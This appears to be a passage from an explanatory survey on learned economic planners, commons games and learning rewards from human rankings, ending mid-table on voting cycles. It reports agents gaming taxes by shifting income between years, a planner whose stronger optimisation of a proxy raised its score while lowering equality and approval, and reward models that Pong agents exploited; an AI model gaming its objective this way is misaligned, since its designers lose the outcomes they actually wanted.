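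Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with no tax, a version of the 2018 United States federal income tax, and the Saez formula. To make the comparison fair, they used the elasticity that gave the Saez formula its highest score. That value was around 3, while a standard regression on the simulated incomes gave an estimate of about 0.87.

With four agents on an open map, the learned taxes beat the Saez taxes by more than 8 per cent on utility weighted by inverse income and by more than 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the margins were about 2 and 8.6 per cent. The percentages for the two measures are not comparable, because productivity is counted in coins, which have a true zero, while the zero point of the agents' utility is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility would change the 8 per cent without changing which tax system scored higher.

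Of the older systems, the Saez taxes always beat the federal ones on weighted utility, but the federal taxes often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. In those cases the planner led the federal taxes by less than it led the Saez taxes, and in one ten-agent map its lead over the federal taxes was not statistically significant.

### What the planner's taxes looked like, and how agents avoided them

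On the four-agent map, the planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and low rates on the brackets on either side. The schedule was therefore neither progressive (rates rise with income) nor regressive (rates fall with income). Transfers from the most skilled agent to the rest were 46 per cent larger than under the other systems.

The two objectives produced similar tax schedules with four agents, but with ten the schedules differed, and rates were lower overall when the planner maximised equality times productivity. This may be because that objective depends on coins but not on labour. If a tax leads someone to work less, the score falls with the lost coins and does not rise with the extra leisure, whereas weighted utility includes both. Zheng and colleagues do not offer such an explanation, because they consider the economy too complex for an intuitive account of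 its taxes.

The differences between learned schedules were larger than training noise alone would explain. Zheng and colleagues found a median distance of 0.15 between schedules from repeated runs with the same map and objective, and 0.57 between schedules from runs where one or both differed. The schedules depended on geography as well as the objective. On maps split by water, with equality times productivity as the objective, the planner taxed low incomes more than incomes of 204 to 510 coins when the two best builders lived on the side with both resources, and less when they didn't.

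High earners learned to lower their tax bills by earning unevenly. Suppose a simplified schedule taxes income between 39 and 160 coins at 50 per cent and the rest at 10 per cent. An agent that earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 59.4 a year, or 118.8 in total. If it earns 39 coins in one year and 261 in the next, it pays 3.9 and then 74.5. It saves about 40 coins on the same total income because its income reaches the 50 per cent bracket in only one of the two years.

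Under a progressive schedule, earning unevenly would push more income into the higher brackets and raise the tax bill. Zheng and colleagues saw no tax gaming of this kind under the federal rates. Their planner lost revenue to tax gaming but still collected the most overall. It had trained against agents that were already avoiding tax, so its score included the lost revenue.

That protection covers only the tricks that the simulation allows. Agents in Gather-Trade-Build can shift income between years, but they cannot hide it from the planner or emigrate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly says that the welfare ranking of these tax systems depends on the chosen welfare function and on agents having no responses outside the modelled actions. The planner's lead over Saez held under both functions that Zheng and colleagues tried, so the choice between those two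 matters less here than the agents, which all pursue one assumed form of utility with great persistence. Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions are not meant for real tax policy.

### Planners since 2025

Later work has changed both the planner and the population. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the planner a learned model of its agents. The model infers hidden traits, such as building skill, from an agent's behaviour and predicts how the agent will react to a rule, so the planner can practise on predicted reactions as well as real ones. In the four-agent tax economy, this planner matched the productivity of one trained with the standard algorithm used in the AI Economist and achieved more equality, so it scored higher on the same function, equality times productivity. A third planner, which had a learned model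 without hidden traits, raised equality but reduced productivity so much that its overall score was lower. A learned tax schedule is therefore only the best that a particular training method has found, and not necessarily the best possible under the function.

*LLM Economist* (2025) replaces the trained agents with a language model. A hundred simulated workers each choose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week, and a language-model planner sets seven tax brackets. The paper compares the planner's schedules with the Saez formula and the 2024 federal rates. Each tax year lasts 128 steps, which pilot runs suggested was long enough for workers to adapt. A schedule's score depends on how a language model simulates people's reactions to taxes, whereas in the AI Economist it depended on what a utility maximiser would do.

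Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, put a language model in charge of policy inside six standard macroeconomic models. They reward it for the simulated economic result because language models can produce policies that merely sound reasonable. In macroeconomic models of this type, equations describe how households and firms respond, so the language model does not face many other learners. The main difficulty is that a policy may take several quarters to have an effect, so it is hard to tell during training which earlier decision produced a result.

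### Four measures for one orchard

All these planners train on a single number. The commons game of Perolat and colleagues, which later papers call Harvest, helps show what a single number can leave out. An apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples are within two squares of it. The chance per step is 10 per cent with more than four nearby, 5 per cent with three or four, 1 per cent with one or two, and zero with none. An agent that thins out a cluster therefore slows regrowth long before the last apple is gone.

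For $N$ agents and an episode of $T$ steps, let $R_i$ be the number of apples agent $i$ collects, $\bar t_i$ the average time step at which it collects them, and $q_i$ the number of steps it spends in time-out after another agent has hit it with the beam. With $G$ for the Gini index of the harvests, the four measures, averaged over episodes, are:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i R_i \qquad \text{equality} = 1 - G$$

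$$\text{sustainability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bar t_i \qquad \text{peace} = N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i q_i$$

Efficiency is the group's apples per step, and peace is the average number of agents in play. Here are three invented groups of twelve agents in an episode of 1,000 steps. The grabbers take 50 apples each in the first 200 steps, leave none on the map and never fire. The fighters each spend a quarter of the episode in time-out but collect 100 apples at an even pace throughout. In the last group, one agent guards a patch and takes 600 apples from it during the episode. The other eleven take 50 apples each from the rest of the map in the first 200 steps, leaving none there, and each spends 50 steps in time-out.

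| Group | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbers | 0.60 | 1.00 | 100 | 12 |
| Fighters | 1.20 | 1.00 | 500 | 9 |
| One owner | 1.15 | 0.56 | 133 | 11.45 |

The grabbers are perfectly equal and peaceful, but they have ruined the orchard. The group with an owner is nearly as efficient as the fighters, but much less equal. Even a clearly named measure like sustainability depends on a choice about whom or what to count. More than half of the owner group's apples come from a patch that lasts the whole episode, yet its sustainability score is close to the grabbers' because the measure averages over agents, and eleven of the twelve finished early. Averaging over apples instead would give about 309.

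The last group resembles one of Perolat and colleagues' experiments, in which only one of twelve agents could use the beam. That agent learned to keep the others out of a territory and harvest there sustainably. It collected more apples than the others, which generally used up the apples on the rest of the map. When all agents had the beam but walls divided the map into regions, inequality was greatest where each region had a single entrance. The first agent to learn to defend a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up.

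When Perolat and colleagues removed the beam, the agents depleted their apples more often, and sustainability was considerably lower. Still, the agents used the beam more than even a designer who cares only about apples would want. Late in training, every agent did better with a policy that used the beam, whatever the others did, but the average harvest was highest when seven agents did not use it.

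It is hard to say how much of this would hold for other agents. Perolat and colleagues' agents cannot talk, bargain or appeal to anyone, whereas people who share fisheries and pastures do all three. Agents that could agree on quotas might get the apples without the time-outs. The measures can conflict whatever the agents are able to do, because the formulas allow one group to score highest on equality and another on efficiency.

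### A planner tested on people

A planner's rules may suit only simulated agents. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by fitting the simulated agents to human data and then testing the resulting rules on new people.

Their game has four players and a pool of 200 units. Each round, the planner hands out some or all of the pool. Each player keeps part of what they receive and returns the rest, which grows by 40 per cent. The pool can never hold more than 200 units, and once it is empty it stays empty. If the planner gives everyone 50 and each player returns five-sevenths, about 35.7, the pool refills exactly and each player keeps about 14.3. Over 40 rounds, each player keeps roughly 571. If everyone keeps everything in the first round, each gets 50 and the game ends. Suppose instead that one player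 keeps all 50 while the other three return their 35.7. The pool refills to 150, and under equal sharing the next offer is 37.5 each. The player who returned nothing has gained 35.7 units and lost 12.5 from the next offer, while the others have each lost 12.5 with no gain.

The simplest remedy is to give more to those who returned more. Koster and colleagues wrote a family of rules that mix this with equal sharing. If the pool holds $R$ and player $i$ returned $c_i$ in the previous round, the player's next offer is

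$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

With $w = 1$ everyone receives the same amount, and with $w = 0$ offers are proportional to returns. Under the proportional rule, a player who returns nothing in one round is offered nothing in the next, so they have nothing to return and never receive another offer.

The researchers recorded several hundred games between people under rules with random values of $w$. They trained neural networks to imitate these players, then trained a planner on the imitations. The planner's outcome function was the total amount that all players kept over the game. It had a memory of the game so far and could see the size of the pool. Finally, 640 new participants played in groups of four, with 40 groups under each of four rules.

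| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | With all four players active | Inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ($w=1$) | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed ($w=0.5$) | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional ($w=0$) | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Players under the learned planner kept about two and a half times as much in total as those under the proportional rule, the best of the hand-written rules. Inequality was low under the equal and mixed rules because most of those games collapsed and left everybody with little. The planner was only slightly better than the mixed rule at keeping players in the game. All four players stayed active to the end in roughly 14 of 40 games under the planner, compared with 12 under the mixed rule, and the average number of active players did not differ significantly. A designer whose value function counted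 only participation would have had much less reason to prefer the planner.

The planner's policy was strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full. When players returned nothing, it typically cut them off for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a larger offer. The planner was not trained to promote equality, but permanently excluding players in this game loses their future contributions, so letting them return can raise the total it was trained to maximise. This result depends on the game as much as on the function. In an economy where one rich player could keep the pool full alone, the same function would give the planner no incentive to readmit the others.

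Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that copies the main pattern. It uses the formula above but makes $w$ depend on the pool, with $w = (R/200)^{22}$. Sharing is equal when the pool is full, but $w$ falls to 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180. Below that the rule is almost purely proportional. In a second experiment with people, the simple rule and the planner both produced more than the proportional rule. The two did not differ significantly in total, and the simple rule was more equal.

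The imitation players had predicted these results well, even for the simple rule, which was not in their training data. This is much stronger evidence than simulation alone, at least for this game and for online participants from Britain and the United States. The effect also lasted as players gained experience. When groups played three games in a row under a retrained planner, the total they kept grew from the first game to the third, while under the proportional rule it shrank.

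Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, studied a similar problem in large networks, where each individual belongs to several overlapping pools. Equal sharing drove cooperation to nearly zero. Proportional sharing kept it at about one half, with a Gini index of about 0.65. Their learned planner reached almost full cooperation, with an index of about 0.3. No people took part, and the simulated individuals followed a fixed imitation rule, changing strategy according to payoffs. Equal and proportional sharing failed in the same ways with Koster and colleagues' human participants, so the failures probably don't depend on fine details of human behaviour. But both games also assume that someone with nothing cannot contribute, and that assumption creates the trap. The numbers may well depend on the imitation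 rule.

### When the score rises and the result gets worse

An outcome function is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that the designer optimises in place of what they care about. Suppose a designer cares about the product of three agents' payoffs but trains a planner on the sum, which is easier to measure. From lowest to highest sum, the four outcomes from earlier are B, D, A and C, and their products are 125, 168, 128 and 72. Moving from B to D raises both the sum and the product, but each later gain in the sum lowers the product. A planner that reaches the highest sum therefore ends at C, the outcome the designer likes least.

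A weak optimiser might have stopped at D. At low scores, an optimiser can often find changes that improve everything at once, so the proxy and the real aim rise together. When those changes run out, the remaining ways to raise the score tend to sacrifice things it doesn't measure.

Errors in the simulation add to the problem. If a planner compares 100 equally good rules, each with a true value of 50 and a typical simulation error of 5, the highest-scoring one will appear to be worth about 62. The more rules it compares, the more luck inflates the top score. A test on real people, like Koster and colleagues', can detect this kind of error, but it cannot show that the function was the right one because it uses the same function.

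Koster and colleagues measured this trade-off in their third experiment. They used the data from their earlier games to build new imitation players and train a second planner, then compared it with the simple rule on 80 groups each. The new planner produced a higher total but clearly more inequality. Players judged the simple rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they would rather have played with it again.

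Both rules were chosen to maximise the total. The researchers picked the simple rule's exponent, 22, from about a hundred candidates because it gave the highest total with simulated players, a much weaker search than the one that produced the other rule. The rule from the stronger search achieved a higher total but less equality and less approval from players, neither of which the function measured. Whether this counts as failure depends on what the designer wanted. Koster and colleagues describe the planner's objective as high social welfare for the group, and on that reading it matters that the group preferred the rule with the lower total.

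Part of the preference may instead come from what participants were told. Those under the simple rule read an explanation of how it worked, while those under the planner learned only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The missing explanation could have made the planner seem less fair, and it could also have changed how people played. It is less likely to explain the whole difference in inequality, because roughly the same difference had appeared among simulated players, who read no instructions.

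Subtracting a penalty for inequality from the total would fix only part of this problem, because the function would still leave out whether players can understand the rule.

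## How rankings of collective behaviour become a reward

A designer who cannot write a formula for fairness or clarity can ask people which of two groups did better, collect many such judgements and fit a reward model to them. Agents then train on the reward model's output instead of a hand-written score.

Researchers had trained simple agents from rankings for years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the method up to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent both the policy and the reward. Recruited annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robots or Atari games and chose between them, taking three to five seconds on average. Meanwhile, the agent trained on a reward model that was continually updated to match the annotators' choices. On the robot tasks, agents trained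 with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a hopping robot learned to do backflips, which are hard to describe in a formula.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same loop on a language model, but had annotators rank several answers at once. The method is now one of several stages in training language models. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method's main use as teaching style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

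### From a ranking to scores

Suppose an annotator ranks the four outcomes from the earlier table in the order D, B, A, C. This ranking gives six pairwise preferences: D over B, D over A, D over C, B over A, B over C and A over C. A ranking of $K$ items gives $K(K-1)/2$ such preferences, so nine items would give 36.

The six choices come from one ranking, so they are not independent. If the annotator misread outcome C and put it first instead of last, three of the six choices would reverse. Lambert therefore describes grouping the pairs from one ranking and averaging over them, so that each counts for a sixth.

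The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item $i$ a score $s_i$, and the chance that an annotator prefers $i$ to $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

If D scores 3 and A scores 2, the annotator prefers D with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

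To fit the scores, the designer looks for those that make the recorded choices most probable. If $w$ is the winner and $l$ the loser of each recorded pair, the likelihood and the loss are

$$L = \prod_{(w,l)} P(w \succ l) \qquad \text{loss} = -\log L = -\sum_{(w,l)} \log P(w \succ l)$$

Maximising the first is the same as minimising the second, which machine-learning papers call the cross-entropy loss. A computer does this in small steps. Each recorded choice raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to $1 - P(w \succ l)$, the probability the model gave the opposite choice. If D has a score of 3 and A has a score of 2, a choice of D widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and a choice of A narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If D wins 73 of 100 comparisons, these changes cancel out when the gap is about 1.

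An agent needs rewards for steps, so the score of a clip $\sigma$ is the sum of the rewards that a neural network $\hat r$ gives to the observations and actions in it:

$$s_\sigma = \sum_{t} \hat r(o_t, a_t)$$

Each comparison adjusts the network, which changes its predictions for every similar situation. A few hundred comparisons can therefore guide an agent through millions of steps.

Annotators can also decline to choose. When they called two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues counted half a win for each. When they could not compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out of the fit. This discards more information when the clips show groups, because an annotator who sees more apples in one episode and fewer time-outs in the other may have good reason not to choose. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective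 Problems*, keep such answers and use them to fit several rewards for each behaviour instead of one. This makes fitting harder. They prove that, with several objectives, no model meeting their requirements has a convex loss, which is bowl-shaped, so that every downhill path leads to the lowest point.

### What the choices reveal about the reward

Scores of 103 and 102 give the same probability as scores of 3 and 2, so however many comparisons the designer collects, they determine the scores only up to an added constant. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that this does not affect the choice of policy, because adding the same number to every possible episode's score leaves the best policy unchanged. But a designer who wants to multiply fitted scores, as the Nash product does with payoffs, would first have to choose a zero point.

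The constant can cause trouble when episodes differ in length. Comparisons of equally long clips cannot show whether every step should earn an extra point, but an agent that gets the extra point will try to make the episode last longer.

The annotator's inconsistency sets the scale of the scores. A gap of 1 means that the annotator picks D 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95 per cent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that noisy choices of this kind carry information about the size of differences, while perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order. If an annotator picks D every time, a larger gap always fits the data better. Christiano and colleagues limited the gaps by penalising large weights in the network. They also assumed that annotators answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so the predicted probability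 cannot exceed 0.95.

Even when the model gets an episode's total reward right, the reward for each step can remain uncertain. If a two-step episode is worth 3 points, the model can give all 3 to the first step, all 3 to the second, or split them. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, comparisons of fragments of episodes can determine how the reward is divided, but comparisons of complete episodes still allow it to be shifted between earlier and later steps.

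All of this assumes that people choose by adding up the reward in what they see. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that a model with this assumption can fail to identify the right reward. An annotator might prefer a clip of a group that manages a nearly bare orchard sensibly to one of a group that wastes a full orchard but collects more apples. A model with this assumption would then learn that apples are bad, or that bare ground is good.

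### Why the comparisons have to continue

As agents improve, they reach situations that the early clips did not contain, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally over and over.

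The same problem could arise in the commons game. Agents that move at random never empty the map, so comparisons of early episodes would include no collapses. A reward model trained on them would learn that more apples are better, without any evidence of what happens when agents take them all.

The designer also has to decide which new pairs to show annotators. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the data and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random, though it seems an efficient use of the annotators' time.

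### One verdict on thousands of actions

If five agents act for 1,000 steps, an episode contains 5,000 actions. An annotator who compares two episodes therefore gives a single judgement about 10,000 actions. The annotator can see the whole map and the final harvests, but each agent sees only a small window around itself and needs a reward at every step.

Part of this difficulty exists with a single agent, because a comparison of two complete runs reveals neither the reward for each step nor the total for each run. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows that an algorithm designed to learn from known totals can learn from comparisons if only the regression is changed, so that it fits the rewards to predict which run is preferred, using logistic regression, instead of fitting them to the totals. With a group, the fitting also has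 to divide the credit among the agents.

*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) addresses both parts with Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP). All agents share one reward model, a network that takes a single agent's local view and action and returns a number. Each agent trains its own policy on the numbers it receives from the model. The comparisons are between complete episodes.

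In the variant called Joint-Episode, the score of an episode $\omega$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over all steps and all $n$ agents:

$$s_\omega = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t} \hat r\big(o^{(i)}_t, a^{(i)}_t\big)$$

The Bradley–Terry model then applies to these totals. Suppose the agents eat 60 clustered apples and 2 lone ones in the preferred episode, and 30 clustered apples and 12 lone ones in the other. Training on this comparison pushes up the reward for every action in the preferred episode and pushes it down for every action in the other. The reward for eating a clustered apple gets 60 pushes up and 30 down, while the reward for eating a lone apple gets 2 up and 12 down. The reward model therefore learns to give less reward for eating lone apples, although no label marks them as important for regrowth.

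The reward model learns correlations between behaviour and rankings, so a single comparison is weak evidence of which behaviour people preferred. If the agents in the preferred episode also happened to walk north more often, the model would start rewarding walking north too, until other comparisons cancelled the effect.

The other variant, Local-Trajectory, compares one agent's path in one episode with one agent's path in the other. It gives each path the ranking of its whole group. If four agents hold back and a fifth strips the trees, their group may still rank higher, and the fifth agent's path then counts as a good example. Caftory and colleagues acknowledge that this signal is coarse, but expect the coarseness to matter less when the agents behave alike.

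In both variants, a comparison counts for more when the gap between its two episodes is larger. The algorithm standardises the gaps in a batch and converts them into weights that grow exponentially with the gap. For three pairs with standardised gaps of −1, 0 and 1, the weights are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Calculating these weights requires knowing how much better one episode was than the other, which a plain ranking does not record.

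### What the Harvest agents learned

Caftory and colleagues tested MARP with five agents in Harvest, the apple-picking commons game, first with efficiency as the aim. For comparison, they used PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from recent play, to train agents on the game's own reward of one point per apple. These agents stripped the map of apples and never recovered, however long they trained. The MARP agents, whose policies were also trained with PPO, escaped the collapse in both variants and settled into stable cooperation.

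Some of the difference may be due to memory. When Caftory and colleagues used DQN, an older algorithm that reuses stored experience, agents trained on their own apples did eventually recover, as they had in Perolat and colleagues' experiments. PPO learns only from recent episodes, and once the agents have stripped the map, those episodes show only a stripped map. MARP's reward model also learns from a store of up to 5,000 episodes, which can include some from before the collapse, and Caftory and colleagues suggest that this helps.

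The comparison also varies both the objective and the use of rankings. Each of the agents that failed learned from its own harvest, while MARP's agents learned from a reward fitted to the group's result. A collective objective might have helped even without rankings. Training PPO agents directly on the group's efficiency would test this, but the reported experiments do not include such agents.

The Joint-Episode reward model gave less reward for eating an apple with no neighbours than for eating one with apples on all four sides, while the Local-Trajectory model showed no significant effect of scarcity. Some of this contrast may come from a slight difference in the tests, since the Local-Trajectory test counted apples anywhere in the agent's view. The Local-Trajectory agents also avoided the collapse, so learning to value lone apples less was apparently not necessary to prevent it. Neither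 variant did consistently better on the group measures.

When the objective was efficiency alone, equality steadily declined in the Local-Trajectory variant. Caftory and colleagues then ranked episodes by efficiency multiplied by equality. The agents at first overharvested more than before, but in both variants they ended with high equality and no loss of efficiency. Adding peace or sustainability to the objective also raised peace or sustainability, respectively. Each new objective required training a new reward model.

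Caftory and colleagues used the equality measure without the normalising factor. Multiplying it by the total harvest of five agents gives a weighted sum of their harvests, with weights of 1.8, 1.4, 1, 0.6 and 0.2 from the poorest agent to the richest. An extra apple for the poorest agent therefore raises the score nine times as much as one for the richest.

It is less clear how a reward based on local views can encourage equality. Suppose the model gives one point for each apple eaten, regardless of where or by whom. Two agents who eat 5 apples each then get the same total as one who eats 10 and one who eats none. To favour the equal result, the model has to learn to reward something an agent can see that tends to go with equality, such as whether the agent leaves apples for a neighbour. Caftory and colleagues conclude that the model captures a group-level notion of equality. Equality did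 rise in their Harvest experiment, but a clue that goes with equality there could fail to do so on another map or with other agents.

No people ranked anything in this study. The "preferences" came from a program that calculated a hand-set measure for each episode and always preferred the higher value. MARP therefore inherits every choice that went into the measure, including how much the poorest agent counts. What the experiment tests is whether a verdict on a whole group can become useful rewards for single agents, and it tests this in one environment, with five runs for the main results. (Caftory and colleagues call it a proof of concept.)

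Human judgements would probably be harder to learn from than a program's. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on comparisons made by people and on comparisons made by a program that knew the true reward. On most robot tasks, the human comparisons were between half as useful and just as useful as the program's. In the Atari game Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips confused the annotators. An episode with five agents is much harder to judge than a two-second clip with one.

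### A separate judge for each agent

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, propose dividing the judging among experts to make it easier. In their method, MAGPIE, each agent has its own expert, who compares two stretches of play and says in which one that agent contributed more to the team. An expert on defenders in a team game then doesn't have to judge the attackers as well. MAGPIE fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to each expert's choices, adds the models' outputs together, and trains all agents on the sum.

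One test simulated a phone factory in which three agents set the working speed for mounting circuits, assembling phones and testing them. The true reward counted finished phones and subtracted penalties for overflowing buffers and energy use. MAGPIE's agents did about as well as agents trained on this reward. Results were similar in three smaller tasks with moving or communicating agents, although MAGPIE's agents did slightly worse in one.

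The experts were again programs. Mu and colleagues wrote a rule for each role, and the rules already contained much of the team's aim. For example, the mounting agent's rule gave credit for the whole line's output and subtracted points when the assembly buffer overflowed. MAGPIE also beat a method with a single judge for the whole team, but Mu and colleagues had that judge answer at random whenever the separate experts disagreed, to imitate an overloaded human. The comparison therefore depends on an assumption about how often real people would be overwhelmed.

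Mu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training on the summed reward leads to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can increase the team's true reward by changing only its own policy. The theorem is therefore about cooperation, not bargaining between selfish agents.

Two of the assumptions matter most. The first is that an expert prefers a change in its agent's policy exactly when the change raises the team's expected reward. The second is that when a change improves one agent's own score, the gain is larger than any combined loss in the other agents' scores. In the commons game, an expert who wanted agent 1 to collect more apples would break both, because agent 1 can gain by taking apples that the others need for regrowth. To satisfy the assumptions, every expert must already know what is good for the group. MAGPIE adds a penalty during fitting to discourage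 conflicts between an expert's choices and the summed score, but the penalty cannot supply a group objective that the experts lack.

With limited data, the guarantee becomes approximate. If each reward model is wrong by at most $\epsilon_r$ per step, no agent can gain more than

$$\epsilon = \frac{2n\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

by changing alone. For three agents, $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01, the bound is 6, which equals an extra reward of 0.06 at every step.

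Even an exact equilibrium may be a poor result. Suppose two agents on a production line can each work slowly or fast, and that the true team reward is the product of their scores:

| Speeds | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Both fast | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| One slow, one fast | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

MAGPIE trains on the sum, so it favours working slowly. Working slowly is an equilibrium because an agent that speeds up alone lowers the team's reward from 20 to 1. The team would do better if both agents sped up together, but an equilibrium rules out only improvements that one agent can make alone. The example meets both assumptions above, so the theorem applies, but it still permits the worse of the two equilibria. The theorem also doesn't limit how unequal the agents' scores can be.

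Adding the models together brings back the problem of units, because an expert who ranks more consistently produces larger gaps between scores. If agent 2's expert were consistent enough to double agent 2's scores, the sums would be 14 for slow and 15 for fast, and MAGPIE would favour working fast. Mu and colleagues' proof for limited data avoids this by assuming the same scale for every agent.

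## What the fitted function computes when people disagree

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise. If annotators pick D over A in 60 per cent of comparisons, the fit gives D a slightly higher score, as if one hesitant person had made every choice. The same percentage could come from two camps, a larger one that always picks D and a smaller one that always picks A. A designer who pools the choices cannot tell these cases apart, and the fitting procedure determines how the camps' preferences are combined even though nobody has decided how they should be.

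### Pooled comparisons amount to a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count. This voting rule gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it.

Suppose the annotators are the three agents from the table of outcomes, and each ranks the outcomes by its own payoff. The last four columns give the points.

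| Annotator | Ranking, best first | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | C, A, D, B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | A, D, B, C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | B, D, A, C | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Borda count | | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

C comes last even though it has the largest total payoff, 23 apples. It gets three points for Agent 1's 18 apples and would have gotten the same three points for 9 apples.

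The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any option. The proof is short. Write $s_a$ for the fitted score of option $a$, and $p(a,c)$ for the share of comparisons between $a$ and $c$ that $a$ wins. At the best fit, no small change to any score reduces the loss, which means that for every option $a$

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_c)}} = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

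The left side is the number of wins the model predicts if $a$ meets every other option once, and the right side is the number it actually gets on average. Now suppose $a$ has a higher score than $b$. The model then predicts more wins for $a$, because $a$ does better than $b$ against every third option and wins more than half of their direct meetings. Since predicted and actual wins are equal, $a$ must really have won more often. Ordering options by wins is the same as ordering them by Borda count. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the order unchanged.)

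The fitted scores for the four outcomes are about 0.53 for A, 0.17 for D, −0.17 for B and −0.53 for C. The model predicts that A beats C in 74 per cent of comparisons and D in 59 per cent, while the true figure is 67 per cent for both. Although these two predictions are wrong, the model correctly predicts how many comparisons each outcome wins in total.

### What happens to strong preferences

An option's Borda count can also be read as its average percentile, which is the average, over people, of the share of options that each person likes less. How strongly someone prefers one option to another matters only if other options lie between them.

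Often this does no harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the order of average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and equally distributed for every option. Disagreement then behaves like ordinary noise. The match can fail when one option matters a great deal to a few people. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from well-off families. Information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, slightly annoys the majority but is very valuable to the rest, and the trained chatbot gives less of it.

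The fitted order can depart from average utility even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. Suppose 60 per cent of people value option P at 10 and the others value it at 0. Option Q is worth 3 to 90 per cent of people and 1 to the rest, and R is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in each pair at least 60 per cent of people choose the option with the higher average. Yet Q gets the highest score, because it wins 40 per cent of comparisons with P and 90 per cent with R, whereas P wins only 60 per cent against each of the others.

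### Whoever picks the options can change the winner

If we add two slightly worse copies of D to the table, with payoffs of (6.5, 5.8, 3.8) and (6, 5.5, 3.5), all three agents prefer D to both copies. Each agent therefore gives D two more points, which raises its score from 5 to 11. A gets two more points from agents 1 and 2 but none from agent 3, who ranks A below the copies, so its score rises from 6 to 10. D now wins, although no agent has changed its mind about A and D, and two of the three still prefer A.

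Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call a voting rule independent of clones if adding a near-copy of one option never changes whether one of the other options wins, or which one. The Borda count violates this badly. Conitzer and colleagues expect near-copies to be common among chatbot responses. Near-copies may well be even more common among recorded episodes, since a group of agents that has settled into a habit will repeatedly produce almost the same outcome.

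The choice of pairs can have the same effect as the choice of options. Suppose annotators compare almost only D with B, B with C, and A with C. The first-named option wins two thirds of the time in each pair, so the fit places it $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, above the second. This puts D 1.39 above C, through B, but A only 0.69 above C. The reward model therefore ranks D above A, even though annotators would choose A over D two times out of three. If the pairs had been drawn uniformly, the same annotators' choices would have put A first. So a procedure for choosing informative pairs, like the one Christiano and colleagues used, can also change the result.

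### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

In the table, A beats every other outcome by two agents to one, so a designer could have picked the majority's favourite. Sometimes no outcome beats all the others. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z.

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | X | X | Y | Z | Z |
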